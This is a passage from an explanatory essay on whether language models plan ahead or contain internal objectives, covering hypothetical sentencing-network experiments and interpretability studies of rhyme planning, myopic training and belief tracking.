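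A network trained on these sentences could learn the formula and represent w without comparing any two sentences. Comparison would be more useful if the simulated judge could choose any combination of ten orders, such as prison, a curfew, drug treatment and compensation. Some orders would interfere with others. For example, a curfew could prevent someone from attending treatment. The judge would check all 1,024 combinations and choose the best. A second simulated judge would follow a long list of fixed rules that usually gives the same result.

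The researcher would train one network on each judge's rulings and look for internal differences between the networks. The networks might not copy their judges' methods, so the researcher would have to work out fully what at least one small network was doing. The researcher would also build a comparison procedure into a third network by hand, to test whether the tools can detect an objective that is known to be there. If they can't, failing to find an objective in a network trained on real rulings would be very weak evidence that it has none.

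A researcher could next train a network on real case files as they stood before the ruling. The researcher would leave out one kind of offence and concentrate on cases in which the offence and the defendant's record alone predict the wrong sentence. Suppose a man with several convictions for dangerous driving has since lost his sight. A rule that adds time for each conviction would give him a long sentence, but a judge who mainly wanted to protect the public would see that he is unlikely to drive again.

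If the network gives him a shorter sentence, the researcher can look for activity that represents the danger he would pose if released. Changing that activity to represent a high danger should bring back the longer sentence. The researcher would then need to find what sets the importance of public safety in the network and increase that importance. Sentences should rise for people who are likely to hurt someone and stay about the same for someone like a retired accountant convicted of an old fraud. If they all rose equally, the researcher would have found a general setting for severity, not an aim of protecting people.

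The same pattern should hold for the kind of offence the network never saw in training. To meet the 2019 definition, the network would also have to score several possible sentences and switch to its second choice when the researcher lowers the score of its first.

Finally, the researcher could change only the judge's name in the file. If the network then gave public safety more weight for a strict judge and less for a lenient one, it would probably be using each judge's aims as facts in its prediction. If the same aims determined its predicted sentences whatever the name, even where this made the predictions less accurate, it would be much closer to having an objective of its own.

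## Language models writing verse and fiction

Mikulik's other example was fiction, but the clearest evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming verse. The end of one line determines what sound the next line must end with, so researchers know what a plan would have to contain and when the model would need it.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic, their employer, had released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised the line, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

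To trace what the model did, the researchers trained a substitute network that imitates part of the model's computation using 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The features that mattered most for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the sound, and these activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit".

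The researchers then tested this account. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, they could make the line end in "green". This worked only at the line break.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words before the rhyme. Those features had helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with an animal. With them suppressed, the model produced wording that led to "habit". So it was writing towards a particular word, which researchers call *backward planning*. *Forward planning* means only that early activity helps to determine the later word.

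When Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the added word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute network missed some of its plans. Across all kinds of task, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The rabbit couplet is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a line, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

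### Other models, other methods

Other researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic keeps its parameters private. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. The model wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

A feature counted as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed something in between, and removed the later word. No feature in Gemma's couplet met these conditions. Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, when the model seems to have combined the sound of "grab it" with the hint of compulsion in "had to", so a model can find this rhyme without planning it.

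The same model sometimes planned ahead when it wrote code. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote a comma partly because it was going to write a "1" several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. On similar problems, it wrote without planning ahead.

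*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest got over 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and did worse when the researchers suppressed its features for the coming noun. Strengthening those features greatly improved the models with four and eight billion parameters, which suggests that they had partly developed the same mechanism.

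Couplets were harder, with the largest model rhyming about 60 per cent of the time. It usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan, then retrieved the sound from the end of the first line as it neared the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the two largest models often rhymed with the new sound, but the words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than those in the original line. The models were planning forward but mostly not backward. In a few couplets, though, a feature for a word such as "night" was active early enough to prepare a short phrase like "in the night".

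In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim. After studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they call planning of this kind "a universal mechanism". To change a rhyme, they took the average difference in activity between lines ending in two sounds and added it to the model's activity at a single position. One Gemma model had written "where true joy will sing", but when they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

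They also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the original sound came back more often than chance would explain. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a stock phrase like "in the night" would bring back the sound even if the model had settled on the phrase only two words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen set a higher standard by asking whether a line written for the new rhyme led to it better than the original line did. Much of the disagreement between the two papers may therefore be about how much preparation counts as planning.

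In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model stores the rhyme while it writes a couplet. On ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the probes did much better at about that distance, and in the larger models they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Of the models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The others kept drawing the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

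| Model | Where researchers intervened | Lines that took the new ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Line break | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Line break | Almost none |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Last word of the first line | Most |
| Qwen-3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | About 40% |

These figures come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. The Gemma-3-27B figure is based on five pairs of prompts and has an error range of 48 to 78 per cent.

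Within a family of models, signs of planning generally grow with size, but size isn't the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama made no use of the rhyme information at its line break. It didn't need to, since a transformer can look back at the first line at any later point and so can rhyme without carrying a plan forward. All of these models learned from human writing, and verse is among the most distinctly human tasks, yet they handle it in different ways, so closeness to human work can't be enough by itself to produce planning.

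### Preparation or by-product?

A network may also hold information about later words without having computed it to help predict them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because a later pass will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next word. In the *breadcrumbs* account, the network computes whatever helps predict the next word, and the results happen to be useful in later passes too.

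Ordinary training can reward both. Let ℓⱼ be the network's loss at position j, and θᵢ the parameters as the network uses them at position i. What the network computes at one position can affect its loss there and at every later position, so training follows the gradient

Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms in which j is greater than i reward preparation. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and kept only those in which j equals i, a method they call myopic training. A network trained this way can still read its earlier activity, but it has never been rewarded for storing anything there for later.

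On an artificial task that requires preparation, the myopic network was nearly useless. In one version its error was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for a normally trained network and 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, however, myopic training raised the loss of a small GPT-2 model only from 3.28 to 3.40, which means that the probability it gave the correct token was typically about 11 per cent lower. A network that couldn't read its earlier activity at all had a loss of 5.33. Most of what GPT-2 passes forward therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the current token. Myopic training raised the loss more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested, so preparation may matter more in the models people use now. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, enough for a couplet but not for a story.

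Interventions show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its "rabbit" features, which is consistent with both accounts. The accounts differ on why training produced these features. They look like preparation for the end of the line, because the next word was only "His". But if the planned ending affects how the whole line is built, the features may help to choose even that first word, which would make them useful immediately as well as later. Myopic training would help to separate these possibilities, but Wu and colleagues applied it to much simpler models.

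Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why predicting text might put little pressure on a model to plan. During training, the model sees the correct text up to each word it predicts. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing does have to continue from its mistakes. If this is right, training that rewards results may favour planning more than training that rewards matching human text, even when both produce the same kind of text.

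### Looking ahead to a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for planning much further ahead than the end of a line. They trained probes on a model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted, better than chance, how long the response would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, and which answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning. When the prompt asked for a story with an animal in it, they also predicted which of four animals would appear.

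Dong and colleagues treat these predictions as evidence of planning, but a prompt can make a response predictable even when the model has no plan. If a story opens beside a pond, a probe that detects the pond can predict a frog even if the model hasn't planned one. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, though the model would have nothing to plan.

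They repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. Some of their probes did well, including those for a Llama model that Dong and colleagues had also used. They then replaced all the activity at the last position of one prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in under 10 per cent of the stories, and in most stories the animal didn't change. The stories also didn't seem to build up to their animals. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

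This makes a successful probe weak evidence that the model has chosen its animal in advance. It doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still attend to the opening of the story, which the researchers had not changed, and a plan might have been spread over several positions.

How far ahead a model prepares may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared networks trained on artificial grammars with networks trained to find paths. In the grammar task, a network's internal activity before each output carried information mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding, it carried a good deal of information about much later ones. This difference makes sense, because the destination can determine the first step of a route, while the end of a sentence often has little bearing on its first word. The result fits the argument from task structure, though information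 about later tokens is not evidence that a network compared several routes.

### Plots, beliefs and characters' goals

None of these experiments tested for planning over thousands of words, which a plot would need. Hanna and Ameisen mention work by Pochinkov, who tried to decode a paragraph's topic from a model's activity just before the paragraph began. Even successful decoding would show only that the topic was predictable.

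A better test would use a detective story in which the model plants clues. Researchers could look for internal activity that represents the cook as the poisoner, change it to represent the gardener, and have the model write the first chapter again. If the clues now pointed to the gardener, the model would have been writing towards an ending it had already chosen. If they didn't, it might have been writing suspicious details without having chosen a culprit yet.

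Stories also require a model to track what each character believes, which is the subject of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). Suppose Anna leaves a letter in a drawer and Ben hides it in his coat while she is out. A model that tracks only the letter's location will have Anna look for it in the coat. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent her false belief that the letter is still in the drawer. This is human modelling in the ordinary sense of representing people, which Mikulik wanted to distinguish from reasoning the way people do.

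The model also has to represent what Ben wants, which is to keep Anna from reading the letter. Researchers could test this by changing the represented goal to returning the letter and checking whether Ben now takes it out of his coat. If he did, they would have found Ben's goal represented inside the model, rather than a goal of the model's own. Changing Ben's goal should affect what he does and leave Anna looking for the letter as before. A goal of the model's own should also show up in stories without Ben and in texts with no characters.

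### Does the couplet involve a search?

The rhyme experiments allow a more direct check of whether a language model meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser, which is a system that searches through possible outputs for those that score well on an objective it represents.

Lindsey and colleagues found alternatives. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and suppressing the first let the second take over. The definition allows a list of only two. They also showed that the model chooses before it reaches the rhyme, because it was already leading up to "rabbit" by the time it wrote "like". It is less clear whether it chose at the line break or a word or two later.

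The claim that the model scores candidate words is an inference. Features for the sound activate words that rhyme, and changing the sound changes which endings are likely, so the model clearly uses rhyme as a criterion. But a rhyming dictionary also lists words by sound without rating them. To rate "rabbit" above "habit", the model would have to weigh how well each word fits both the carrot and the rhyme. The strength of a word's features might serve as this rating, much as the strength of a route does in the Sokoban agent, but the experiments don't establish what the strength of a word's features measures.

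The couplet experiments also don't show that the model compares candidate words. In the Sokoban agent, competing routes suppress each other through connections between them, but the couplet experiments show nothing similar. "Habit" might have replaced "rabbit" because the model compares the two, or because each word separately makes its own ending more likely and "habit" was the strongest one left. Researchers could test this by slightly strengthening "habit" at the line break and checking whether the activity for "rabbit" falls in later layers.

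The "green" experiments give some reason to doubt that the model checks its plan against the rhyme. One poem began, "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall". With "green" added, the next line ended in "wet and green", which doesn't rhyme with "fall". The Sokoban agent, by contrast, often resisted edits that would have trapped a box. The researchers may have added "green" too strongly for the model to reject it, but the result looks more like control in Demski's sense than selection, because the model steers towards its target word whether or not the word is a good choice.

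Even if later work found the missing score and comparison, the objective would be limited. The model was looking for a rhyme because the prompt asked for a couplet, and it wouldn't look for one when writing a shopping list. The aim is also that of the poem's author rather than the character in the poem, and it lasts only until the end of the line.
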